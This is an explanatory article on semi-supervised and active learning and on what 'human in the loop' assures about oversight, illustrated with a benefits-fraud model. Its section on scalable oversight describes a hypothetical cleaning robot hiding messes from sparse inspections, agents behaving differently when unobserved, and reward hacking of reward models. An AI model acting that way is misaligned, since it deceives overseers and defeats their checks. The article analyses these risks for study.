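# Human in the loop in semi-supervised learning: what it guarantees about oversight

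## Two meanings of "human in the loop"

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of cases with known answers and a larger set without them. A model here is a program that assigns an answer to each case it receives. Engineers, lawyers and officials use "human in the loop" for almost any arrangement in which a person takes part in the work of an automated system. The phrase can mean the people who supply the known answers before training, or the people who review the model's answers once it is in use. When laws and organisations cite a human in the loop as proof that someone oversees a system and is accountable for it, the phrase usually refers to the reviewers.

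### Labels, outputs and confidence

Suppose a benefits agency holds 100,000 past claims. Caseworkers have investigated 1,000 of them and marked each one "fraudulent" or "legitimate". This mark is the claim's label, the answer attached to a training case. Nobody has checked the other 99,000 claims, so they are unlabelled. Researchers write the recorded facts of a claim (declared income, household size, date of application) as *x* and its label as *y*.

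In supervised learning the agency would train its model on the 1,000 pairs of *x* and *y* alone, to learn a rule for labelling new claims. In semi-supervised learning it also uses the 99,000 claims for which it has only *x*. *A survey on semi-supervised learning* (van Engelen and Hoos, 2019) gives the purpose as a model that performs better than one trained on the labelled cases alone. It states that a necessary condition for this is that the distribution of the cases, *p*(*x*), carries information about *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of each label given the facts. The unlabelled claims help to show where the two groups lie if fraudulent claims tend to resemble one another and to differ from legitimate ones, but they add nothing if the two kinds look alike in the agency's records. In pseudo-labelling, a common technique, the model itself labels some of the unlabelled cases and then trains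 on those labels.

The attraction is cost. An agency accumulates claims without effort, but a label may take a caseworker a day of telephone calls.

After training, the model labels a new claim "fraudulent" or "legitimate", usually with a confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. In a neural network, this number commonly comes from a last step called softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. Confidence may differ from how often the model is right. Suppose the agency investigated 200 claims that the model had called fraudulent with a confidence of 0.95, and found fraud in 140. The model would have been right 70% of the time. Ma, Du and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep Learning Approaches for Medical Imaging Under Varying Degrees of Label Availability* that deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, can be overconfident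 in this way.

### What the method requires and what the law requires

Semi-supervised learning requires some labels, which usually come from people, but it does not require people for anything else. Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* describes two main techniques for coping with a shortage of labels. Active learning assumes an "oracle", such as a human expert, who labels the cases that the model selects. Semi-supervised learning uses the unlabelled cases "without querying human experts". Ma and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of medical imaging.

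The techniques are less distinct in practice because a developer can combine them. Zhou gives the example of training several models side by side and sending a person the cases where the models' confident predictions conflict. The agency could do this and involve its caseworkers throughout training, but they would still be labelling past claims. Neither technique requires anyone to look at the output on a new claim before the agency stops a payment.

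A duty to have a person review decisions comes from law or from the agency's own policy. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a law paper about responsibility for what AI agents do, defines a human-in-the-loop requirement as one for a person to supervise or authorise AI decisions. This definition doesn't depend on how the developer trained the system. The EU's data protection regulation also concerns how an organisation reaches a decision, since it restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". If the agency had paid caseworkers to label all 100,000 claims and trained a fully supervised model, it would owe claimants whatever review it owes them now. If it used semi-supervised learning only to sort scanned letters by language, it might owe nobody a review. So when a supplier tells the agency that semi-supervised learning "requires a human in the loop", that is true of the labelling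 but doesn't establish whether a person must review the decisions.

### From control rooms to machine learning

Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, traces the idea of a human in the loop to supervisory control, the study of how people run automated machinery. He quotes Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which human operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer "closes an autonomous control loop" with the process. The loop is a feedback loop like that of a thermostat, which measures the temperature, switches the heating and measures again. In process control, according to the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), the operator can become part of the loop by switching to manual control. In that usage, an operator who only watched the dials was outside the loop, but many people would now call the same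 operator a human in the loop.

The idea passed from control engineering to the design of computer interfaces and then to machine learning. Rahwan describes hiring workers to label training data as a simple form of human in the loop. Marking an email as spam is another. A person who does this helps improve the filter but has no say over what it does with other people's mail.

Rahwan then separates these uses, which make a system more accurate, from using a human to regulate it. He gives the human regulator two functions. One is to spot and correct misbehaviour, as when a credit-scoring system rejects an adult because someone mistyped her age and a person notices the error from her photograph. The other is to be accountable, bearing the consequences of a mistake and so having a reason to prevent it. He also warns that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests an expert in the loop solves the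 problem of regulation, which he doubts for systems that affect a whole society.

Later writers have kept the broad usage. *A Survey on Active Learning and Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning* (Budd, Robinson and Kainz, 2019) reviews the roles people might play in both developing and deploying diagnostic software. The glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers people who provide guidance, correct errors "or make final decisions". The benefits agency could meet that definition with the 1,000 labels alone.

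### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about autonomous weapons use finer terms. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot act until a person tells it to, on the loop if it acts by itself but a person can abort the action, and out of the loop if no human action is involved. A blog post, *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?*, quotes a US Air Force planning document of May 2009 that expected people to move from "in" to "on". The post links the move to staffing, since fifty combat air patrols would need 150 pilots instead of 570 if one crew controlled several aircraft. This account is second-hand, but the economic motive is plausible and applies beyond weapons. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* makes a similar point about companies that deploy AI agents, since reviewing every decision would drastically slow the technology and reviewers cost money.

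At the agency, a human is in the loop if a payment stops only after a caseworker approves the stop. A human is on the loop if the payment stops at five o'clock unless a caseworker cancels the stop before then. Humans are out of the loop if the model's output stops the payment at once and nobody can prevent it.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the difference between being "in" and "on" the loop is causal, and that the spatial wording obscures this. They define a person as in the loop if the decision process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. They call this involvement constitutive and compare the person to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. This involvement is corrective, and the person is like a switch. An older, influential scale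 of automation puts the two arrangements on adjacent levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto it. Baum and Laux object that these levels differ in kind. For example, when the agency's caseworker is ill, payments continue under an approval rule but stop at five o'clock under a veto rule.

The answer depends on the process. If the agency's software flags claims by itself, subject to a caseworker's correction, but stops payments only with the caseworker's approval, the caseworker is on the loop for flagging and in the loop for stopping payments. The answer also depends on timing. A manager who audits last week's decisions every Monday, or who sets limits in advance on what the software may do, has a corrective role in Baum and Laux's scheme, but neither activity changes the decision on a particular claim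 the way a veto before five o'clock does. The caseworkers who labelled the 1,000 past claims fall outside the scheme because it covers only systems in operation.

A constitutive role guarantees little about oversight. If sign-off is compulsory, a caseworker who clicks "approve" 300 times an hour without opening a file is still a human in the loop. Baum and Laux accept this but deny that such a person is an overseer. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. They also treat oversight as a corrective role by definition. That is partly a stipulation, since a caseworker who must approve each stop can also refuse one, and refusing is an overseer's work. Baum and Laux reply that one person may hold both roles, but that whoever has to keep a process running may lose the critical distance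 needed to judge it.

A caseworker with a veto presents the opposite difficulty. If she reads a flagged claim, agrees with the model and does nothing, the result is the same as if she had never read it. Baum and Laux point out that her attention still matters, because she would have stopped a bad output. But the agency cannot tell whether she read the claim unless it records which files she opens.

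These terms are not yet settled. *Metis AI* (2026) classes ordinary human-in-the-loop review as "supervisory" and keeps "constitutive" for work that a person performs with AI support, which it calls "human-in-the-lead". The caseworker who clicks "approve" is therefore supervisory in *Metis AI* but constitutive for Baum and Laux. Baum and Laux's test is easier to apply because it depends only on the design of the workflow. A person's role is constitutive if the workflow would produce nothing without them. But a claimant probably cares more about who exercised the judgment, which a diagram of the workflow can't show.

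### Four claims behind one phrase

When the agency tells a claimant that a human is in the loop, it may be asking her to believe any of four things:

1. A person contributed to the system.
2. A person could have intervened in the decision.
3. A person examined this case.
4. A person answers for the decision.

Suppose the model classifies a housing claim as fraudulent with a confidence of 0.95. In the first case, the software stops the claimant's payments overnight, without holding the claim for review or giving anyone a chance to veto the decision. Caseworkers influenced the decision, because their labels on 1,000 earlier claims shaped the model's output, but none of them could have intervened, and some may have left the agency before she applied.

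Now suppose the agency adds a queue, where flagged claims wait until five o'clock and any caseworker can cancel a stop. That day the queue holds 400 claims, and the two caseworkers on duty open 60 of them. Her claim is not among the 60. A caseworker could have cancelled the stop, but nobody examined her case. Requiring a caseworker to approve each stop would not necessarily help, because one caseworker could select all 400 claims and approve the stops together, which would put a human in the loop for every claim even if she read none of them.

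Suppose instead that a caseworker does review the case, but no one is accountable for the decision. She opens the file, compares the bank statements with the declared income and leaves the payment stopped. When the claimant asks for the reasons, the agency's record lists only a "system decision", with no name. The caseworker was on a temporary contract that did not require her to explain anything, and the software supplier replies that it only provides scores. The agency has never made an official responsible for justifying stopped payments or correcting wrongful ones.

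None of the four claims guarantees the other three. The agency's rules might make its director answerable for every stopped payment, including thousands she will never see. Rahwan allows for such distant accountability when he counts an autonomous vehicle's programmers, who work over a development cycle of several years, among the humans who could bear the consequences of its mistakes. A caseworker might study a file carefully but have no authority to change the outcome.

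## How a few human labels train a model on many unlabelled cases

The caseworkers labelled 1,000 of the agency's 100,000 past claims. The simplest way to also train on the other 99,000 is self-training, which repeats pseudo-labelling over several rounds.

### Self-training step by step

1. The agency fits a model to the 1,000 labelled claims.
2. The model predicts a label for each of the other 99,000 claims, with a confidence.
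3. The training software keeps every prediction whose confidence reaches a threshold, often 0.95, as a pseudo-label. It sets the remaining claims aside.
4. The software trains the model again, on the caseworkers' labels and the pseudo-labels together.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4. Some claims that fell short of the threshold may now pass it.

The model gives each possible label *c* a probability *p*(*c*|*x*) for a claim *x*. The pseudo-label is the label with the highest probability, and the software keeps it if that probability is at least the threshold, τ (tau). The caseworkers finish labelling before step 1, and none of the steps requires anyone to look at a pseudo-label.

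*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which retraining a model on its own confident predictions can work as well as training it on the true label of every case. Those predictions must be correct, and retraining must gradually raise the model's confidence on the cases it has not yet labelled.

The first condition rarely holds completely. Suppose the agency's model ends with 70,000 pseudo-labels, of which 4% are wrong. People supplied only 1,000 of the 71,000 labels now in the training set, or 1.4%. The 2,800 wrong pseudo-labels outnumber the human labels by almost three to one.

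The added labels may still improve the model overall, because 67,200 of them are correct. Correct labels on similar claims would mostly outweigh errors scattered at random, but a model tends to make the same mistake on similar claims, so its errors come in groups.

### FixMatch

The best-known modern version of pseudo-labelling is FixMatch, which Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020) developed at Google for classifying images. It adds consistency regularisation, which trains the model to give the same answer when the software alters an image in ways that should not change its label.

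FixMatch makes two altered copies of each unlabelled image. The weak alteration shifts the image slightly and flips it half the time, while the strong one distorts it heavily. The model predicts a label for the weakly altered copy. If its confidence reaches a set threshold, this prediction becomes the pseudo-label, and the model trains to give the same label to the strongly altered copy.

Training consists of many small adjustments that reduce a number called the loss. FixMatch computes the loss on one batch of images at a time, in two parts:

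ℓₛ = (1/B) Σᵢ H(pᵢ, pₘ(y | α(xᵢ)))

ℓᵤ = (1/μB) Σᵢ 1[max(qᵢ) ≥ τ] · H(q̂ᵢ, pₘ(y | A(uᵢ)))

total loss = ℓₛ + λᵤℓᵤ

The symbols mean the following:

- ℓₛ is the average loss on the labelled images and ℓᵤ the average loss on the unlabelled ones. Σᵢ adds up the terms for all images *i* of that kind in the batch.
- B is the number of labelled images in the batch, and μ is the number of unlabelled images for each labelled one. Sohn and colleagues used 64 and 7 in their main experiments, so a batch held 448 unlabelled images.
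- xᵢ is a labelled image and pᵢ its human label, written as a probability of one for the right class and zero for the others. uᵢ is an unlabelled image.
- α is the weak alteration and A the strong one.
- pₘ(y | …) stands for the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible labels *y* of an image.
- qᵢ is the model's set of probabilities for the weakly altered copy of uᵢ. Its largest value, max(qᵢ), is the confidence, and q̂ᵢ is the pseudo-label, the class with that largest value.
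- τ is the threshold, 0.95 in these experiments. The term 1[…] equals one when the condition in the brackets is true and zero otherwise, so an image below the threshold adds nothing to the loss.
- H is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the target label. It is 0.05 if the model gives that label a probability of 0.95, and 4.6 if it gives it 0.01.
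- λᵤ sets the weight of the unlabelled part, and was 1.

Human labels appear only in the supervised loss, ℓₛ. The unlabelled loss compares the model's answers on two copies of the same case, so it is almost zero when the model confidently gives the same wrong answer to both.

Sohn and colleagues tested FixMatch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40 labels (0.08% of the training images). Pseudo-labelling without the altered copies reached 50.22% with 250 labels, so consistency regularisation contributed a great deal. FixMatch's accuracy was less stable with 40 labels, varying by about 3.4 percentage points across five selections of labelled images, compared with 0.3 points with 250 labels.

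These results used more human knowledge than the 40 labels. The labelled set contained exactly four images of each class. If 2% of the agency's claims were fraudulent, 40 claims chosen at random would probably contain one fraud or none. The researchers also knew that a flipped picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. It is hard to find an equally safe change to a benefit claim, since a small change to the declared income could turn an honest claim into a false one. The researchers could report 88.61% only because all 10,000 test images had known labels.

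### What pretrained models changed

FixMatch trained its networks from scratch. Developers now usually start from a model already trained on millions of other images, which has weakened the case for methods like FixMatch. Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with plain fine-tuning, which adjusts a pretrained model using only the labelled cases. They chose six image datasets that are hard for pretrained models and tested each with two numbers of labels. They used two pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, and two techniques that adjust only a small part of a model, LoRA and AdaptFormer. The table gives average accuracy over the twelve tests.

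| Set-up | Labelled cases only | FixMatch | Ensemble self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with LoRA | 55.7% | 53.7% | 60.5% |
| CLIP with AdaptFormer | 55.6% | 53.7% | 61.0% |
| DINOv2 with LoRA | 56.0% | 47.6% | 61.2% |
| DINOv2 with AdaptFormer | 51.6% | 47.7% | 61.5% |

FixMatch did worse on average than training on the labelled images alone. SoftMatch, a later related method, beat labelled-only training with CLIP but not with DINOv2. The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' own method, which has several fine-tuned models vote on each pseudo-label and keeps all the results, without a threshold. So unlabelled images can still help if the pseudo-labels are good enough.

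Some of the saving in labels now comes from training a network on unlabelled data first. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a network learned from unlabelled images and was then frozen. A simple classifier on top of it reached 90.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels, and further labels hardly improved it.

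How much semi-supervised learning helps also depends on how many labels fully supervised training would have. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (Marini, 2023) adapted FixMatch to satellite images of debris, algae and ships. The adapted method beat fully supervised training when labels were few and did slightly worse when they were plentiful. An agency with 1,000 labels can't tell from CIFAR-10 results whether semi-supervised learning would do better on its claims. To find out, it would have to train a second model on the labelled claims alone and compare both models on claims whose answers it knows.

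### How a model learns its own mistakes

A model that trains on its own wrong answers can become more confident in them. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call this confirmation bias and define it as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels. Suppose the agency's model calls an honest claim fraudulent with a confidence of 0.96. That passes the threshold, so the model trains on the claim as a fraud. In the next round its confidence in that answer is 0.99. Similar honest claims that had scored 0.90 now pass the threshold too, so the mistake gets harder to undo with each round.

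Arazo and colleagues show the effect on the artificial "two moons" dataset, in which 1,000 points form two interlocking crescents and only four points in each crescent have labels. Simple pseudo-labelling divided the points with a straight line that ignored the crescents, which a person looking at the plot would see at once. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, simple pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.40%, which fell to 7.16% when they added mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two images and their labels and makes a model less overconfident. But with only 500 labels, the error rate with mixup alone was 32.10%.

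Their explanation starts from the sizes of the two sets. If every case counts equally, the loss is

N_l × (average loss on labelled cases) + N_u × (average loss on pseudo-labelled cases),

where N_l and N_u are the numbers of cases of each kind. At the agency these are 1,000 and 70,000, so fitting the pseudo-labels matters 70 times as much as fitting the caseworkers' labels. A random batch of 100 claims would contain, on average, 1.4 that a person had labelled. Arazo and colleagues therefore require a minimum number of human-labelled cases in each batch, and FixMatch's fixed ratio of one to seven has a similar effect. This helps the model retain what the caseworkers taught it, but it repeats the same 1,000 claims and adds nothing about claims unlike them.

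*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) measures confirmation bias by the accuracy of the pseudo-labels at the end of training, and finds that the bias worsens with fewer human labels. It suggests that much of the damage happens early in training, when the model has little to learn from except the human labels. A mistaken or unrepresentative label therefore matters more when there are 40 labels than when there are 4,000.

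### Why a higher threshold leaves confident errors

Raising the confidence threshold removes errors only to the extent that the model is less confident when it is wrong. If the model gives a wrong label a confidence of 0.995, a threshold of 0.99 will keep that label.

A higher threshold also discards correct labels. Suppose the agency raises it from 0.95 to 0.99 and keeps 40,000 pseudo-labels, of which 3% are wrong. The change removes 1,600 errors but also 28,400 correct labels, and the 1,200 remaining errors still outnumber the caseworkers' labels. *CoVar* (Liu, He and Liu, 2026) found the same trade-off on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection in which a model labels every pixel of an image. As the threshold rose, the pseudo-labels became more accurate but their number dropped sharply. The model's confidence was also often close to its maximum and only weakly related to accuracy.

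In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) tested a task closer to ordinary use. They trained a pretrained network to sort photographs of the sky into seven groups, such as clear sky and mixed cloud, using between 1% and 40% of 10,000 training labels and a confidence threshold of 0.95. With 100 human labels, the model produced an average of 3,418 pseudo-labels. Its mean confidence in them was 98.4%, but only 94.6% were correct, which means about 185 were wrong. The ratio of wrong pseudo-labels to human labels fell as human labels were added, and with 3,999 human labels, about 90 of the 4,000 pseudo-labels were wrong.

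Even these fairly accurate pseudo-labels brought no consistent benefit. Bou Dagher and colleagues compared the model with a control that trained for the same number of extra steps on the human labels alone. The model's accuracy was between 0.65 points lower and 0.12 points higher than the control's. They attribute the lack of consistent benefit mainly to the choice of images, because the high threshold favoured clear skies, which the model already recognised, over mixed cloud, which it often got wrong.

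The researchers could count the errors only because the dataset contained the true label of every image, which they withheld from the model. Without those labels, the agency would see the 98.4% confidence but not the 94.6% accuracy.

Better measures of reliability help only in part. Calibration adjusts a model's confidence to match how often the model is right. With well-calibrated confidences, the agency could learn that about 2,800 of its pseudo-labels were wrong, but not which ones. Liu and colleagues' method measures how the model divides the remaining probability among the other labels, and rates a prediction as less reliable when one of them stands out. This improved results on PASCAL VOC, which has many classes. It can't help the agency because each claim has only two possible labels, so all the remaining probability goes to the one other label.

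### When similar cases have different answers

Two assumptions make precise the earlier condition that unlabelled cases must carry information about the labels. The smoothness assumption is that cases close to each other usually share a label. The cluster assumption is that cases form groups whose members mostly share a label. If both hold, a model can infer the labels of many cases from a few labelled ones, and the boundary between "fraudulent" and "legitimate" should run through regions with few claims.

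Zhang and Virtanen (2026), in *Should Pseudo-Labels Share Mini-Batches with Labeled Examples?*, build the assumption into a rule for pseudo-labelling audio recordings. A pretrained network turns each recording into a list of numbers, so that software can measure the distance between any two. When each recording belongs to only one class, the rule gives an unlabelled recording a class as its pseudo-label only if at least two labelled recordings of that class are closer to it than any labelled recording of another class. In tests that used the dataset's own labels in place of a human annotator's, the rule came first among four training procedures in 202 of 240 comparisons.

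Zhang and Virtanen also prove a condition under which the rule makes no false assignments to a class. Every recording outside the class must be at least a distance *s* from all the labelled members and within a distance *h* of some labelled non-member. In the rule's default form, no false assignment can then occur if *h* is no greater than *s*.

The agency's labelled claims may not be representative of the unlabelled ones. Suppose it chose the 1,000 claims it investigated from tip-offs. Twelve of them showed several employers in one year and an income that rose and fell from month to month, and all twelve were fraudulent. The unlabelled claims include 1,400 from honest seasonal farm workers, whose records look the same. Because these claims form a tight cluster around the twelve labelled frauds, the model marks all 1,400 as fraudulent, with a confidence of 0.97. They make up half of its 2,800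 errors.

The model is wrong about every seasonal worker, but 96% of its pseudo-labels are correct, and no labeller would notice the error. The caseworkers labelled the twelve frauds correctly, so rechecking their work would find nothing wrong. Setting aside some of the 1,000 claims as a test would not help, because none of them came from an honest seasonal worker. An ensemble could easily agree on the wrong answer, since all its members would have learned from the same labels. Active learning often sends people the cases on which the model is least confident, but the model is very confident about these workers. A random audit of 200 pseudo-labels would include about four of them, but self-training does not require such an audit.

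### Evaluating a fraction of a system's behaviour

Human judgment is also scarce for systems that act. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries actions and receives a reward, a number that scores how well it did. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discusses an office-cleaning robot. Its reward would ideally measure how satisfied a user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, but nobody can do this after every cleaning. The paper uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of ensuring that a system behaves well when people can seldom evaluate it fully.

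One of their proposals is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent aims for a high reward across all its episodes but sees its reward for only a small fraction of them, such as one office in a hundred. The evaluated episodes are like the agency's labelled claims. The software may choose them at random, or the agent may request the evaluations that would teach it most. An agent could ignore the unevaluated episodes, but it would then learn very slowly.

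To do better, the robot needs easily checked signs that predict the full evaluation. It might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" usually agrees with a detailed inspection, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort. It also has to learn when these signs fail. Amodei and colleagues argue that this could discourage deception. Hiding a mess under the rug would please the user at a glance but would stop that reaction from predicting the real reward, so the robot would avoid it.

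This argument holds only if the inspector looks under the rug, and does so often enough. Suppose the robot hides a mess in 10 of 10,000 offices and people inspect 100 offices chosen at random. The chance that they inspect at least one of the ten is about 10%. Amodei and colleagues presented the approach as an untested research proposal. They suggested starting with simple tasks, such as balancing a pole with the reward visible in a random 10% of episodes, then moving to video games in which the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one.

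People can estimate an upper limit on the failure rate across all episodes by evaluating a random sample. If they evaluate *n* episodes and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If they find no failures in 1,000 of 100,000 episodes, the rate is probably under 0.3%. That still allows for nearly 300 failures, and it doesn't show where they are. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm, since 300 families left without benefit payments would matter more than 300 dusty offices.

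The calculation also assumes that the evaluators recognise failures and that the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone will evaluate it. It applies only to the agent that produced those episodes, so further training can make the result out of date. If the agent requested the evaluations itself, the sample is not random, and its failure rate may differ greatly from that of the remaining episodes. Evaluating an episode afterwards can't prevent harm done during it.

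### Reward models and AI feedback

Amodei and colleagues also suggested training a second model on the evaluated episodes to predict the reward for the others. Such a model is now called a reward model, and its predictions serve much the same purpose as pseudo-labels.

Developers of language models adopted the idea on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score *r*, commonly by assuming that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

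1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. The language model then generates many new answers, most of which no person reads, and learns to produce answers that score higher.

Errors in a reward model can do more damage than errors in pseudo-labels, because training changes the language model's answers to raise their scores, whereas the agency's past claims stay the same. If the people comparing answers slightly preferred confident ones, the reward model may overrate confidence, and training will push the language model towards sounding confident even when it is wrong. Amodei and colleagues call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. They note that freezing the reward model in advance stops an agent from tampering with it, but also stops the reward model from learning anything further. Developers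 can collect new human comparisons as the language model changes, but this brings back some of the labelling they had hoped to avoid.

AI-generated feedback further reduces the share of judgments that people make. Another language model, or a copy of the same one, compares the answers according to instructions or principles that people have written. A developer could write 20 principles and a model could use them to make a million comparisons without a person judging any of the answers. This is much cheaper than hiring people, and a model can apply a written rule to far more answers than people could read. But the judging model may miss the same errors as the model in training, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is good. People can check some of the comparisons themselves, with the same limits as any other sparse evaluation.

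## Which cases reach a person, and what the person is shown

Suppose the agency can pay its caseworkers to investigate 500 more past claims. If it picked the claims at random, most would probably be ordinary honest ones that the model already labels correctly. In active learning, the model's outputs determine which claims the caseworkers investigate, so that each new label improves the model more. Once the system is in use, similar rules determine which new claims a reviewer opens. In both cases, people can correct the model's error on a claim only if the software sends them that claim.

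### Uncertainty sampling

The most common rule is uncertainty sampling, which sends people the cases on which the model is least certain. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, gave the method its name. It repeats four steps until the person stops labelling:

1. The software trains a model on the cases labelled so far.
2. The model estimates the probability of each label for every unlabelled case.
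3. The software picks the few cases on which the model is least certain.
4. A person labels them, and they join the training set.

With two possible labels, the least certain case is the one whose probability is closest to 0.5:

x* = argmin |p(fraudulent | x) − 0.5|

Here "argmin" means the unlabelled claim *x* with the smallest difference. A claim with a probability of 0.52 therefore reaches a caseworker before one with a probability of 0.90.

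There are several ways to measure uncertainty when a case can have more than two labels. *Active Learning* (2014), a set of university lecture slides, lists three:

- Least confidence picks the case with the largest 1 − p(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the most probable label.
- Smallest margin picks the case with the smallest p(y₁ | x) − p(y₂ | x), where y₁ and y₂ are the two most probable labels.
- Entropy picks the case with the largest −Σᵢ p(yᵢ | x) log p(yᵢ | x), which is high when the probability is spread over many labels.

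With only two labels, all three rules rank the claims in the same order, but they can disagree if the agency adds a third label, "clerical error". For example, the model might give the three labels probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 for one claim, and 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 for another. The smallest-margin rule would pick the first claim, because its top two labels almost tie, while the other two rules would pick the second.

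Uncertainty sampling can save a lot of labelling when one label is rare. Lewis and Gale tested it on 319,463 news headlines, using ten categories that each covered fewer than one headline in 200. For each category, they began with three headlines that belonged to it and added four labelled headlines in each of 249 rounds. For some categories, random sampling needed up to 500 times as many labels to train an equally good model. They point out that if one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain none. Software, not a person, supplied the labels during the test by looking up each headline's recorded category, so the result assumes a labeller whose answers always match the records.

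The method also relies on the model to estimate where it is wrong. Lewis and Gale acknowledge this and add that a single model tends to underestimate its true uncertainty. For this reason, the method would rarely select the claims of the honest seasonal farm workers.

Developers still use it widely. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 144 people who work on language processing. Respondents described 33 recent active-learning projects with human annotators, and uncertainty sampling was the most common way to choose cases. In 39% of the projects, labelling stopped when the budget ran out, while 30% stopped after testing the model on a separate set of reliable labels. Most respondents were satisfied, and 28 of the 33 said they would use active learning again. But the researchers had emailed 601 people who had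 published papers on active learning, so the sample probably favours people who like the method.

People usually label cases in batches, but the 50 least certain claims may be nearly identical, in which case the caseworkers learn little after the first few. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) uses pseudo-labels to reduce this repetition. The software picks one claim, draws a pseudo-label for it from the model's probabilities, updates the model as if that label were true, and then picks the next claim. It runs several versions of this process with different pseudo-labels. Once the batch is full, people label it and their answers replace the pseudo-labels. The model's guesses about the first few claims therefore influence which other claims people see. Hu and Mussmann report better results than with other batch methods, but they note that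 plain uncertainty sampling has often matched or beaten more elaborate Bayesian methods.

### Sending people only the doubtful parts

A person doesn't have to label a whole case. Ma, Karakuş and Rosin (2025), in *Integrating Semi-Supervised and Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation*, ask people to correct only the suspect parts of pseudo-labels. Their models assign a class, such as "road" or "tree", to every pixel of an image. The method works as follows:

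1. A model gives every pixel a pseudo-label.
2. The software marks a pixel as suspect if the model's confidence is below a threshold, or if a second, smaller network predicts an error there. The second network learns to spot errors by comparing pseudo-labels with the true labels on labelled images.
3. The software compares each suspect pixel with the labelled pixels of each class in the same image, using two measures of distance. If both measures pick the same class, the software assigns it.
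4. If the measures disagree, a person labels the pixel.
5. If more pixels need a person than the budget allows, the software keeps the pseudo-labels.

Ma, Karakuş and Rosin added the second network because low-confidence pixels are mostly at the edges of objects, so selecting only those may miss real errors elsewhere. They tested the method on aerial photographs of Vaihingen, a German town, and scored each version by how far the predicted areas overlapped the true ones, with 100% as a perfect match. Semi-supervised learning alone scored 53.9%. Adding manual labels for low-confidence pixels raised this to 55.6%, and the second network raised it only slightly more, to 56.2%. The full method, which includes automatic repair, scored 61.5%, so most of the improvement came from step 3, where no person checks the result. The manual labels came from the existing dataset, so the tests don't measure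 how well people would label scattered pixels.

This method would probably not have helped the seasonal workers. The model assigned high confidence to their pseudo-labels, and the second network would never have been trained on an error in a claim like theirs. Even if the software had marked their claims as suspect, both distance measures would have placed them close to the twelve labelled frauds.

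### The reject option

Once a model is handling new claims, the agency can let it decide some of them and pass the rest to a person. In an early version of this idea, called the reject option, the model gives no answer when its confidence is too low. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the field to a 1970 paper by Chow, who studied the trade-off between a model's accuracy and the share of cases it rejects.

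The rule comes from comparing two costs. Let a wrong answer cost 1 and a referral cost *c*. If the model has a well-calibrated confidence of *p*, its answer will be wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Answering is cheaper than referring the case when

1 − p < c, or p > 1 − c.

If a caseworker's review costs a tenth as much as a wrong decision, *c* is 0.1 and the software refers every claim on which the model's confidence is below 0.9. Over many claims, this rule minimises the number of wrong answers the model gives plus *c* times the number of referrals. Some systems instead limit the share of cases that the model may refer. An agency with enough staff to review 1,000 claims a month might refer the 1,000 for which the model's confidence is lowest.

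This calculation doesn't include the caseworker's accuracy. The cost of a referral is the same whether she is right 99% of the time or 50%, and whether or not she understands the kind of claim she is reviewing.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replace the fixed cost of a referral with the loss from the person's own decision. They call this learning to defer. In simplified form, the two methods minimise

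reject option: Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) · L(model, yᵢ) + sᵢ · c]

learning to defer: Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) · L(model, yᵢ) + sᵢ · L(person, yᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the true label of case *i*, and sᵢ is one if the model passes the case to a person and zero if it decides the case itself. L is the loss from a decision, such as one for a wrong answer and zero for a right one. The agency can still add a charge for the person's time. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, which is rarely true of real reviewers.

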